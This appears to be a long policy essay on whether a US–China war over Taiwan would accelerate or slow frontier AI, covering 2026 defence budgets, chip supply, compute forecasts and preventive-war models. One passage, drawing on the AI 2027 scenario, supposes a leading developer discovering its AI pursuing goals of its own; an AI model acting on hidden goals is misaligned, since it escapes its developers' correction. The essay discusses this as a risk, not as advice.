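In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025) find that a 10% rise in government-funded research leads companies to raise their own research spending by 5% to 6%, which suggests that government money does not replace theirs. They use data on industries across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and on individual French firms. Comparing industries directly is misleading, because governments may favour industries that are already growing. The paper therefore uses predicted changes in defence research, which depend less on how an industry is doing.

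If the same held for AI, a military build-up would speed up commercial AI too. But the percentages cannot be applied directly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the government spends $10 billion a year on AI research and companies spend $200 billion. An extra $1 billion from the government, a 10% increase, would then lead companies to spend another $10 billion to $12 billion, or 5% to 6% more, which is hard to believe. The effect may well run in the same direction, but its size probably depends on how much of an industry's research the government already funds.

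Moretti and colleagues also find that government research in one country raises private research in the same industry abroad. An American military programme could therefore speed up Chinese companies as well as American ones, although export controls and secrecy probably weaken that effect between the two countries.

**The military as first customer**

Ruttan argues that the American military advanced technology even more by buying it than by researching it. He examines aircraft, nuclear power, computers, semiconductors, the internet and space technology, and concludes that each would have reached the market much later without the military. The Korean War led IBM to enter the commercial computer market. By 1953 the Army Signal Corps was paying for about half of transistor development at Bell Laboratories, which had invented the transistor. In 1960, defence-related buyers still accounted for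 almost 80% of semiconductor sales, and their orders let manufacturers learn to make chips cheaply.

Most of this happened during the Cold War, so it supports the claim that the prospect of war speeds up technology. But Ruttan picked six successes and had no comparable group of technologies that developed without military help. *Review article*, published in an economics journal, found the book's research too casual to support its conclusions. Unlike early semiconductors, AI chips already have very large buyers in the hyperscalers, so they don't need the Pentagon to fill that role. Ruttan himself thought military buying was unlikely to produce revolutionary technologies again without a major war.

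### What the Pentagon asked for in 2026

The United States went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and its defence budget is a small test of whether war increases spending on AI. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reports that in April the Pentagon asked for a record $1.5 trillion for 2027, 42% more than in 2026. The request included $29.5 billion for AI supercomputers and secure data centres, according to *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization* (Edwards, 2026). MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* gives a total of $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, which probably includes the $29.5 billion. This spending would add to demand for the kind of chips that train frontier models, though $46 billion is less than a quarter of Goldman's outdated forecast for private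 investment.

By November the Pentagon seemed unlikely to get most of this money. The $46 billion was part of a separate $350 billion bill, which Republicans hoped to pass through a procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Mike Rogers, the Republican who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, said that bill was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). He thought a smaller bill might be needed to cover the shortfall that operations in Venezuela and Iran had left in the defence budget.

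Senators saved nearly $69 billion of the Pentagon's plans by moving them into the regular budget. Of that, $40.6 billion goes to long-term contracts for missiles and other munitions, $9.4 billion to missile defence and $5.7 billion to F-35 aircraft, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*. These three items total almost $56 billion, so most of the AI infrastructure cannot have been included. The committee says in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that the year's military operations showed how low American munitions stocks were.

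The war also took money from AI software. Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon’s AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, explains that commands buy most of this software from the same accounts that pay for training and maintenance, which the Iran war drained. In June the White House asked Congress for $87.6 billion in emergency funds, but none of it was specifically for the AI software that Trump had just told the military to adopt. Lackey works for a company that sells such software, so he has a stake in this argument, but the senators' choices fit his explanation.

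In a short war, a government may first spend money on replacing the weapons it has fired. A long war against China would probably relax budget limits much more. During the Second World War, the US Office of Scientific Research and Development had more trouble finding skilled researchers than money, according to Gross and Sampat.

China's government does not publish how much it spends on military AI. Outsiders have to estimate the amount from contracts and official statements, so no reliable comparison with American spending is possible.

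### Drones need little compute

Ukraine has been the main testing ground for AI in combat. Both sides jam radio signals, which can cut a drone off from its pilot just before it strikes. Some drones therefore carry software that recognises the target on camera and steers the last part of the flight without the pilot. The software runs on a small onboard computer that needs far less power than a data-centre chip.

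Even a million of these drones would use little compute by the standards of frontier AI. If each drone's computer could do 1% as many operations per second as an H100, together they would have as much compute as 10,000 H100s. That is 0.5% of the compute Broadcom shipped for Google in the third quarter of 2026.

Most drone spending goes to airframes, motors, radios and explosives, so American spending on drones could rise enormously with little effect on the race for computing power. The Pentagon asked to raise the budget of its autonomous warfare group from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion in one year, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). The Senate committee offered the group an extra $3 billion.

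Other military work does need frontier models. A better model can find more weaknesses in an enemy's computer networks, and running thousands of copies at once takes a great deal of compute. Better models and more compute also help with reading intercepted messages and comparing plans for a campaign. American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude, the AI model made by the American company Anthropic, since 2024. A war like the one in Ukraine mostly raises demand for cheap, specialised systems, but a war between the United States and China would involve far more cyber operations and intelligence work, so it would probably raise demand for frontier compute as well.

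### Governments and AI companies

A government can also use the law to get more from AI companies. The Defense Production Act, passed during the Korean War, lets the president put government orders ahead of private ones. In a war, this could let the military get chips before the companies that had already ordered them.

The Trump administration threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic in early 2026. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon told Anthropic in autumn 2025 to remove all its restrictions on military use of Claude and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them, but would not allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, which it thought Claude could not yet carry out reliably. On 24 February Pete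 Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a risk to the military's supply chain, or might use the act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February, the day before the attack on Iran, Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products and accused it of putting American lives at risk. Hegseth then declared it a supply chain risk. In August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism. The court pointed out that within days Hegseth had proposed treating Anthropic both as essential to national security and as a threat to it.

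The Pentagon won a second case in September under a different law. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that an appeals court in Washington ruled, by two votes to one, that training restrictions into Claude counts as manipulating the product, even if Anthropic has good motives. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of defence work but does not bar it from the rest of the government, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

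The dispute is good evidence that officials preparing for conflict lose patience with restraint, but weaker evidence about the pace of the race. The Pentagon wanted to use existing models more freely, and it did not ask Anthropic to train new ones faster. It also left itself fewer models to choose from by excluding a leading developer. The larger effect may be on other companies, which have now seen what can happen to a company that refuses. A company that wanted to pause training during a war would have reason to expect worse treatment.

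The rules have loosened too. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed in June, replaced a 2024 memorandum from the Biden administration. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift from prioritizing caution to prioritizing speed. The new memorandum also directs agencies to end agreements with companies whose "pattern of conduct" conflicts with the administration's policy, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026).

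Actual fighting has added to the pressure. In May, Michael told a senator that the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons needed updating, partly because of lessons from Iran. The administration has still shown some caution. Three days before the June memorandum, Trump signed an order that set up checks on AI models' cyber capabilities, though they are voluntary.

### Losing the lead that pays for caution

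War could also make the race more reckless by making it closer. A developer that is eight months ahead can spend six months on safety and still finish first. If it is only two months ahead, the same work would put it four months behind.

*AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from the AI Futures Project, describes a race between a leading American company, OpenBrain, and a Chinese rival, DeepCent. In a discussion under the forum post *AI 2027 versus World War 2027*, one commenter argues that a war over Taiwan could cut off American supplies and leave China with about as much compute as the United States. Neither company would then have a lead, so if OpenBrain found that its AI was pursuing goals of its own, it could not slow down to fix the problem without falling behind.

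The model by Roussel and colleagues supports this reasoning, because it shows a clear leader as much more willing to pause than a country evenly matched with its rival. A war that reduced the United States from a clear lead to an even match would make it much less willing to pause, even if nobody in Washington had become more aggressive.

The argument holds only if the two countries end up with nearly equal compute. Losing the supply of new chips would not make them equal at once, because the United States starts with about seven times as much compute as China and a blockade would leave installed chips in place. The war would have to last for years, or destroy many American data centres, before the two stocks were close.

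A smaller advantage in compute can also last longer if everyone is growing more slowly. Suppose the United States has four times as much compute as China, and China's compute grows 2.5 times a year. China would reach the present American level in about 18 months. Suppose instead that war cuts the American advantage to two to one, but also slows China's growth to 1.25 times a year. China would then need about three years to reach the American level, so the American lead would have doubled in time, which is what safety work needs.

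Another commenter in the same discussion thinks war would delay dangerous AI in both countries, because lost trade, cyberattacks and damage to power grids would slow development. If so, both countries would have more time for safety work, though neither could be sure its rival would use the time that way.

### Whether America could build the chips itself

The historical cases differ from AI because the United States in the 1940s could build most of what it needed at home. It had the land, steel, electricity and engineers, and no enemy could reach its factories. When Japan's conquests in early 1942 cut off about 90% of its natural rubber, a vital import, a crash programme replaced most of it with synthetic rubber by 1945.

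People who expect conflict to speed up the race can fairly ask why chips would differ from synthetic rubber. One difference is that chemists already knew how to make the rubber, and American companies could build the plants. A leading-edge chip fab needs machines that only ASML in the Netherlands makes, and engineers with years of experience with the process, many of whom are in Taiwan. TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in May 2020 and started volume production in late 2024. That took longer than the Manhattan Project, even though it was peacetime and every supplier was available. Chips from Arizona still have to go to Taiwan for packaging.

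More money would do little to increase the supply of chips in the short run. Chip factories are already fully booked, so a wartime government with a huge AI budget would mostly take chips from other customers. Moretti and colleagues found that government spending on research increases private spending on it, but research can grow when companies hire more people and open more laboratories. Their finding may not hold when governments and companies are bidding for the same fixed supply of chips.

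A determined government could still move installed chips from commercial work to frontier training. Suppose frontier training used 20% of American AI compute and the government raised that share to 60%. This would triple frontier developers' compute almost at once, an increase that would otherwise take about 14 months if their compute grew 2.5 times a year. The government could do this only once, and further growth would have to come from new chips.

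## The case that war would slow AI by cutting off chips

Most new AI chips pass through Taiwan, so a war over the island would stop most of the growth in compute. People who think war would slow AI believe this loss of supply would matter more than anything governments want.

Bloomberg Economics expects that a war between the United States and China would severely limit the world's access to logic chips, which do a computer's calculations, according to Insurance Journal (2026). RAND's *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* describes an exercise in which people from the US government and chip-dependent industries worked through a Chinese attempt to unify with Taiwan. They found that there were generally no good short-term options for dealing with the lost supply.

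### What could happen to the fabs

In a blockade, TSMC could keep making chips until it ran short of fuel, chemicals or spare parts, which might happen soon because Taiwan imports almost all its fuel. Without Korean memory to package with them, the chips piling up on the island would be mostly bare processors. Once the blockade ended, though, TSMC could package those processors and recover far sooner than if it had to rebuild its factories.

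The forum post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* says a shooting war would probably destroy much of Taiwan's chipmaking, whichever side did the damage. *TSMC Risk*, an essay in the technology newsletter Stratechery, points out that Chinese missiles could do this without an invasion. One side might also disable the fabs on purpose. Chips already installed and fabs in other countries would keep working, but the lost supply would return only as fast as companies could build replacements.

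China might also capture the fabs in working order. They are far better than China's own, but according to the forum post, China would probably gain little from them. Part of TSMC's advantage is its engineers' knowledge, some of which only a few people have, and China would struggle to get these engineers to cooperate. ASML would also almost certainly stop servicing its machines there.

Captured Taiwanese fabs would also help China little at first, because they would supply processors, while China's worst shortage is memory. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, but that China will make enough high-bandwidth memory for only about 240,000 of them. The fabs would become more valuable from about 2028, when Epoch AI expects the poor performance of Huawei's chips to hold China back more. By then, Nvidia should get nine times as much compute as Huawei from each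 gigabyte of memory, partly because TSMC makes denser chips. If captured fabs let Huawei close that whole gap, its 2028 output would rise from about 1 million H100-equivalents to 9 million, still less than a tenth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in peacetime.

China could get Taiwan's chips without running the fabs itself. The forum post suggests that a blockade, or the seizure of some outlying islands, could end in a deal in which the United States loosened its export controls or gave China access to technology from TSMC or ASML. Production would continue, but more of it would go to China. An American government that did not expect much from AI might not see this as a large concession.

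### What would keep running elsewhere

The main American fallback is TSMC's site in Arizona. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that the site's first fab is increasing production and already makes a profit, and that the second was due to start receiving machines in late 2026 and the third in September 2027. The first fab uses a 4-nanometre process, but Nvidia's new Rubin chips need a 3-nanometre one. The second fab should begin making 3-nanometre chips in 2027, according to *TSMC Schedules Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase; Second Fab Targets 2027 3-Nanometer Output* (EconoTimes, 2026).

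Much of what TSMC makes in Arizona is not for AI. Apple is the largest customer there and will take more than 100 million chips in 2026, according to DIGITIMES's *蘋果成台積電亞利桑那最大客戶 2026年迎逾1億顆美製晶片* (2026). In a war, the US government could order TSMC to make AI processors instead. Phone processors measure roughly 100 square millimetres, while Nvidia's current AI processors each use two pieces of silicon of up to about 850 square millimetres apiece. If Apple's chips are all the size of a phone processor, the same area of silicon would make almost 6 million AI processors, about as many as Nvidia will sell in 2026. The real number would be perhaps half that, because larger pieces are more likely to contain a defect and some of Apple's chips are smaller. Even 3 million would be a large supply, so a shortage of silicon might not be the worst problem.

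War would probably cut off packaging, since Arizona's chips still go back to Taiwan for it. TSMC does roughly 90% of the world's advanced packaging, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on weak points in the AI supply chain. In January 2026 the company was still applying for permits to build its first American packaging plant, according to Lee, Hung and Blanchard's *Chipmaking giant’s profits surge as AI boom drives expansion plans* (2026). By July it was planning as many as ten fabs and two packaging plants in Arizona, but it had not given a construction timetable, according to TechSpot's *TSMC plans include at least four more 2nm fabs*. If war came in 2027, Arizona would probably be making processors that hardly anyone could package into finished AI chips.

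Samsung and Intel can also make advanced chips, but they couldn't quickly start making Nvidia's designs. A chip has to be designed for a particular manufacturing process, and Stratechery says it takes years to get one working on a new process. Most design companies have therefore stayed with TSMC. Samsung's main fabs are also in South Korea, which would be close to the fighting.

Inventories would keep computing power growing for a few months after deliveries stopped. Epoch AI counts chips when companies receive them, but getting them running in a data centre can take longer. If sales grow 2.5 times a year, the last three months account for about 20% of all the compute ever shipped. If installation takes three months, the compute in use would grow by about a quarter after the last delivery. Companies are unlikely to have many other chips in stock, since they already want more than they can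 buy.

### How long replacements would take

C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, says a new fab takes two to three years to build. In January 2026 he expected that year's investment, then $52 billion to $56 billion, to add almost no output in 2026 and only a little in 2027. He expected most of the new supply in 2028 and 2029. TSMC has since raised the investment to $60 billion to $64 billion, according to TechSpot. It is building about 20 factories around the world and considering Texas for another site, according to Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ*.

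Wartime disruption would be a bigger obstacle than money. TechSpot puts the cost of building and equipping one of the most advanced fabs at $25 billion to $35 billion. Ten would cost $250 billion to $350 billion, around a third of what companies now invest in AI each year, which Epoch AI says is approaching $1 trillion. But Wei's estimate of two to three years assumes peacetime conditions, with every supplier delivering and TSMC's own engineers available, and a war could take away many of those engineers.

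Estimates of the recovery time vary widely. The forum post cites one report that says other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and a discussion that predicts early-2000s levels of microprocessor production for perhaps 15 years. Twenty months looks too short, because even a normal fab takes longer to build. Fifteen years is probably too long for AI chips, since that estimate covers all microprocessors and AI companies could outbid most other buyers for the remaining factories. The second and third Arizona fabs should also be well advanced by the end of 2027. Three to five years seems a reasonable guess for AI chip production to return to its prewar level.

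### How far behind the world would fall

Let K be the compute stock when the war starts, g the factor by which it normally grows in a year, and s the share of new chips that the war cuts off. After one year, the stock is

K × (1 + (g − 1)(1 − s)).

A g of 2.5 fits both the recent growth in chip sales and Epoch AI's finding that total capacity grew 2.6-fold in the past year. TSMC's share of advanced packaging suggests an s of about 0.9. With these values, the stock would grow by 15% in the first year of the war instead of 150%. In peacetime it would grow by 15% in less than two months, so after a year of war the world would be about ten months behind the peacetime trend.

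The result hardly depends on g. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in 2025, assumed growth of 2.25 times a year, and Epoch AI has also estimated 3.3 times a year since 2022. With either number, the world still ends up about ten months behind. The share of chips lost and the length of the cut-off matter much more. For a cut-off of T years, replace g in the formula with g to the power T. The table shows how many months behind its normal path the world's compute would be when the cut-off ended.

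| Share of new chips lost | 6-month cut-off | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| 70% | 4 | 7 | 12 | 14 |
| 90% | 5 | 10 | 18 | 24 |
| 100% | 6 | 12 | 24 | 36 |

These numbers are based on the surviving factories continuing to increase their output 2.5-fold each year, which is optimistic for a world at war. If their output stayed flat, the delays in the 90% row would be 5, 11, 22 and 33 months.

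The loss of old chips would also matter more than it does now. Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips because new ones far outnumber them, which would no longer be true during a cut-off. If a tenth of the world's chips failed each year and nobody could replace them, the 15% growth would shrink to 5%.

Rebuilding adds to the delay. If production takes four years to return to its pre-war level and then grows as fast as before, the world stays almost four years behind its pre-war path. If output fell to a tenth of its pre-war level for two years and climbed back steadily over the next two, the stock of computing power would slightly more than double in those four years, compared with 39-fold growth on the pre-war path.

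Compute probably wouldn't have grown 39 times even without a war. Epoch AI says that sustaining the growth in AI companies' compute will eventually require chip production to speed up, which would take dramatic economic changes when investment is already near $1 trillion a year. If growth was about to slow, the world would lose less compute to a long war than this calculation suggests.

### American and Chinese compute after a war

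The world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to ship another 23 million during the year. A cautious round estimate for the end of 2026 is therefore 40 million. If this total is divided like all the compute sold since 2022, the United States will have 72% of it, or about 29 million, and China 10%, or about 4 million.

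Losing Taiwan would cut the growth of American AI computing power from 150% a year to about 15%, assuming a tenth of the chip supply survived. China would lose the foreign chips it buys or smuggles, and its companies could no longer rent American ones in other countries, but it would still have its own factories. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026. About 40% of this depends on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. Without foreign memory, Huawei could make about half a million. Other Chinese companies also design AI chips, but they compete with Huawei for the same memory.

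After one year of war, the United States would have about 33 million H100-equivalents and China about 4.5 million, so the American advantage would still be a little over seven to one.

A longer war would change the balance more. The next table assumes that Chinese factories, where they keep running, add half a million H100-equivalents in the first year and a million in each of the next two. It also assumes the surviving tenth of American supply stays flat. Stocks are in millions of H100-equivalents.

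| After three years of war | United States | China | American advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the American supply survives and Chinese fabs keep running | 37 | 6.5 | 5.7 to 1 |
| The American supply stops completely and Chinese fabs keep running | 29 | 6.5 | 4.5 to 1 |
| A tenth of the American supply survives and Chinese fabs stop | 37 | 4 | 9 to 1 |
| The American supply stops, half of American data centres are lost and Chinese fabs keep running | 14.5 | 6.5 | 2.2 to 1 |

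The United States would remain ahead in every case. The figures probably understate its lead in training frontier models, because most of the chips China could add in a war would be Huawei's, and Epoch AI reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers. DeepSeek went back to using Nvidia chips.

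Hendrycks and colleagues argue that an invasion would damage the West's ability to develop and use AI much more than China's. They are right in absolute terms. In the first year, the United States would lose about 39 million H100-equivalents that it would otherwise have added, while China would lose between 5 and 6 million, even if it would otherwise have kept getting a tenth of all new chips. But both countries would lose about 90% of what they had expected to add. The argument would become stronger as the war went on, because China is increasing its memory production, while the United States would be waiting for new fabs and packaging plants.

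China would catch up with the United States only under very favorable conditions. Epoch AI considers an optimistic scenario in which a huge expansion of Chinese memory production lets Huawei make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. If that happened during a war, Huawei made 4 million in 2029, and the United States received no new chips for four years, China would have 21 to 27 million by the end of 2030, close to the American 29 million. China seems unlikely to manage such an expansion while fighting the United States, and the United States seems unlikely to build no chips in all that time.

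The forum post *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?* is much more pessimistic about the American lead. It simulates what an invasion would do to the compute of OpenBrain and DeepCent, the American and Chinese companies in *AI 2027*. The invasion cuts the flow of chips to OpenBrain by a factor of 12 to 18, and the US government responds by giving it American rivals' chips, which multiplies its compute by 2.5. Even so, in one version with an invasion in March 2026, DeepCent's total computing matches OpenBrain's by the middle of 2028. But the simulation assumes that DeepCent's compute keeps growing fivefold a year after the invasion. On Epoch AI's figures, Chinese factories would add only about 12% to China's stock of chips in the first year, so DeepCent would have nowhere to get the chips for that growth.

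Chinese fabs might not keep running either. They still use foreign machines, and a US blockade could stop spare parts and materials from arriving. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that this would make production harder without ending it, and that bombing would be the surest way to shut the fabs down. The United States might bomb them if Taiwan's fabs had already been bombed, though attacking the Chinese mainland would raise the danger of nuclear war. China could also try to disable American fabs with cyberattacks, and the United States would probably respond in kind. If nobody was still making chips, the United States would benefit because it has the larger stock.

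Epoch AI also traced chips through the industries that use them and estimated that China's economy as a whole is 2.7 times as exposed to chip supply shocks as that of the United States. The estimate includes chips in cars, phones and factory machines, so it is not a measure of AI compute. But if much of Chinese industry were short of chips, the government might find it harder to keep AI developers supplied.

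### Could AI keep improving without new chips?

Moving chips from commercial work to training would help only briefly, because frontier developers are used to very fast growth. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about five times a year since 2020, twice as fast as the world's stock of compute. At that pace, raising training's share of American AI compute from 20% to 60% would replace only about eight months of growth, and raising it to 100% would replace one year. Developers would not want to use every chip for training, since customers pay for much of the other work and the chips also run AI models that help with research.

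Better algorithms also let developers do more with the chips they have. According to Epoch AI, the cost of running a model at a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. Some of that decline comes from better hardware, which would stop arriving. The rest could continue during a war, so existing AI would keep getting cheaper and spreading.

Whether the frontier would keep moving is less clear. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) measures progress by time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. It assumes that

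future horizon growth = (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth) × future compute growth.

The paper applies this to OpenAI's own forecasts of its spending on compute, and finds that a slowdown most delays AI's ability to do longer tasks and to perform more reliably. In a Taiwan war the effect would be drastic. If compute went from growing 2.5 times a year to growing 15% a year, its doubling time would rise from about nine months to five years, and a time horizon that had been doubling every four months would take about 26 months to double.

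This would be right if researchers needed more and more compute for experiments to improve algorithms. *AI 2027* treats algorithms as less dependent on compute, and attributes about half of past progress to them and half to added compute. If the algorithmic half continued at full speed, the loss of Taiwan would slow progress to a little under 60% of its usual pace, and a one-year cut-off would delay progress by about five months instead of ten. Algorithm research does need experiments, so the true delay is probably between those two figures.

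**If very capable AI is close**

A cut-off matters much less if developers already have the chips they need. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project published an update shortening its forecasts. Everyone who wrote it now thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slow down.

*AI 2027*'s 2025 compute forecast projected that the world would have 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, which matches another year of 2.5-fold growth from 40 million. If a war began in January 2027 and cut off 90% of new chips, the world would have 46 million instead. The leading developer would then need 2.2 times its usual share of the world's compute to have as much as it would have had without the war. Merging American companies' compute would be enough if it produced the 2.5-fold increase projected in the invasion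 simulation. By the end of 2028, however, the world would have 61 million H100-equivalents instead of 250 million, and a merger on that scale would not make up the difference. So if the short forecasts are right, a war in early 2027 might hardly delay the AI they describe, provided that the US government quickly pooled the chips and the data centres survived. If such AI is still several years away, the same war could delay it by years.

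**Which comes first**

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that a war could easily come before such AI, for unrelated reasons. China is building barges for landing troops, and its frequent exercises around Taiwan could quickly become a blockade. Xi may also want to take the island in his lifetime. When the post appeared, a prediction market put the chance of an invasion at 22% by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030. The post says 22% is perhaps a bit high, but criticises AI forecasters for leaving war out altogether. In one scenario it mentions, China blockades Taiwan only in 2034, and only because of American cyberattacks on China's AI programme.

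At the time, some *AI 2027* forecasters expected superintelligence in the 2030s, and the post concedes that its argument is weaker for anyone confident of an earlier date. If the market's numbers cover a period starting around the beginning of 2026, they imply roughly an 11% chance of invasion each year. At that rate, the chance that an invasion comes first is about one in nine if the AI arrives at the end of 2027 and one in two if it arrives at the end of 2032. Such a market is weak evidence, and the US intelligence assessment that China has no plan to invade in 2027 suggests a lower risk in the near term. But the market did not count blockades, which would cut off chips just as effectively.

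Even if countries developed AI that can do research before a war, the war would limit how much each could do with it. The number of copies a country can run depends on how many chips it has, and cutting off the chip supply would keep that number close to where it was when the war began.

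## Would a state that is falling behind attack?

A war over Taiwan could start for reasons unrelated to AI, but the race might also cause one. A country that expected its rival to build superintelligence first might attack while it still had a chance of winning. Some people think the damage a war would do restrains the race, and they expect the leading country to see this danger and slow down. Those who think conflict speeds up the race expect the country behind to respond by building faster, which gives the leading country no reason to slow down.

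Political scientists use "preventive war" for a war that a country starts because it expects to be weaker later. James Fearon set out the logic in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War destroys lives and wealth, so two countries can usually find a way to divide what they are disputing that leaves both better off than fighting would. One reason they may fail to agree is that a country that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength. Fearon calls this a commitment problem.

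### When fighting now beats waiting

Suppose everything two countries dispute is worth 100 over time. The country that is falling behind has a chance p of winning a war now, and a smaller chance q of winning once its rival has pulled ahead. Fighting reduces its payoff by C. A share k of the value comes before the shift in power, and the rest comes afterwards.

If the country fights now, it can expect 100p − C. If it waits, the most its rival can give it before the shift is everything, which is worth 100k. After the shift, the rival has to offer only what the weaker country could get by fighting then, which is 100q − C. The weaker country therefore attacks if

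100p − C > 100k + (1 − k)(100q − C).

If 100q is less than C, the weaker country can no longer threaten war, and the last bracket becomes zero.

For example, let p be 50%, q be 10%, C be 20 and k be 10%. Fighting now is worth 30 and waiting is worth at most 10, so the country attacks. If the rival also loses 20 from the war, it too ends up with 30, and the war has wasted 40. Both would do better with a permanent split of 40 for the weaker country and 60 for its rival. But once the rival had pulled ahead, it could take back the 40, and the weaker country couldn't stop it. Both countries know this in advance, so the deal fails even though neither has misjudged the other.

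The table shows how low the country's later chance of winning would have to be before attacking now would be better than waiting, with p kept at 50% and k at 10%. The middle column uses Fearon's condition. The last column assumes a more generous rival, which would let the weaker country keep a share equal to its chance of winning.

| Cost of war | Attack pays if the rival will offer the minimum and q is | Attack pays if the rival will be generous and q is |
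|---|---|---|
| 5 | below 44% | below 39% |
| 20 | below 42% | below 22% |
| 35 | below 41% | below 6% |
| 40 or more | never | never |

A higher cost of war makes attack less attractive in both columns. But with a grasping rival, the cost hardly matters until it reaches 40, because the rival would later use the weaker country's fear of war against it. The cost matters much more with a generous rival, so a leading state that can convince others it will not abuse its power is better protected from attack at the same cost of war.

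A larger expected loss of power, by contrast, makes a country more willing to attack. With a generous rival, a country that expected its chance of winning to fall from 50% to 40% would attack only if war cost less than 4. If it expected a fall to 10%, it would attack at any cost below 31.

A sudden leap to superintelligence is much more dangerous than a gradual widening of the gap in chips. If the rival pulled ahead slowly, so that k were 40% instead of 10%, a war with losses of 10 or more would never be worthwhile. The rival could offer a lot in the meantime, and the weaker country would have less to lose afterwards.

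A country that is behind can also try to catch up. Suppose its rival is generous, war costs 20, and its later chance of winning will be 10% if it does nothing. Fighting is worth 30 and waiting is worth 19. If it could keep its later chance at 30% by spending 5 on its own AI, racing would be worth 32, so it would rather race than attack. A country that can still catch up will probably do the same, and then fear of the future speeds up the race without causing a war.

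### The leader may have more reason to attack

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) develops a framework of variables that affect the risk of preventive war and applies it to three AGI scenarios. Burdette and Demelash conclude that war is unlikely, but they think a country is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one.

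Fearon's condition suggests why. Before AGI exists, a country that is behind has to guess how much weaker it will become, and it would have to attack a rival that may already be stronger. A country that has AGI knows what the technology can do and may be able to win with few losses. Suppose the stakes are worth 100, and AGI gives the leader a 90% chance of winning a war with losses of only 10. If that chance would fall to 50% once its rival also had AGI, attacking now would be worth 80 to the leader, while waiting would be worth 55 even if the rival were generous. A country that was behind, with a 30% chance of winning and losses of 30, would gain nothing by attacking, however bad its future looked.

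If the winner might attack the loser, coming second is more dangerous, and both countries have more reason to try to come first. This weakens the argument that fear of war restrains the race. But a monopoly does not always lead to an attack. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not bomb the Soviet programme, although some Americans wanted it to.

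Whether a state that is falling behind would attack depends largely on what its leaders believe. According to the newsletter Import AI, this creates a dilemma for AI experts, because telling governments how powerful AI could become would help them prepare but might also convince them that they must not let a rival get there first. Even a small added risk of war matters. In the earlier break-even calculation, if a war would cost $300 trillion, an added risk of about a quarter of a percentage point was enough to cancel the gain from racing.

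### Would losing the race leave a country defenceless?

The danger of preventive war depends on how much power a country would lose if it lost the AI race. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, contains conflicting views on this.

Fearon, who also wrote a chapter of the collection, thinks a nuclear-armed country would lose much less by falling behind than people fear. To overcome that country's nuclear deterrent, a rival with AGI would have to destroy all the country's weapons in one strike or stop nearly all from arriving. The strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at almost the same time, and nobody could test the plan beforehand. If the plan had 1,000 independent steps, each with a 99.9% chance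 of working, the chance that they all worked would be only 37%. A near-perfect missile defence would not be enough either, because a desperate country could smuggle bombs in or send them by sea.

Fearon's example is North Korea, which has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy but is very hard to invade because it has nuclear weapons. Before nuclear weapons, he says, the stronger side could expect to win a war between great powers. Now the side willing to risk more nuclear damage can prevail. A country that cares most about its own survival could therefore protect itself even after losing the race for AGI.

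In the model's terms, Fearon's chapter implies that C is enormous and that q stays high for anything a country considers vital. But he accepts that AGI could help a country take territory that its opponent cares less about. For example, China might use better targeting to disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. AI could therefore affect the outcome of a Taiwan war without threatening either power's survival.

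Brundage worries that AI could transform the military balance within weeks or months. He predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. During the Cold War, the superpowers had years to develop deterrence and ways to talk in a crisis, and they set up a hotline only after the Cuban missile crisis. If a government thought its rival was about to make its nuclear weapons useless, it might attack before it knew whether this was true.

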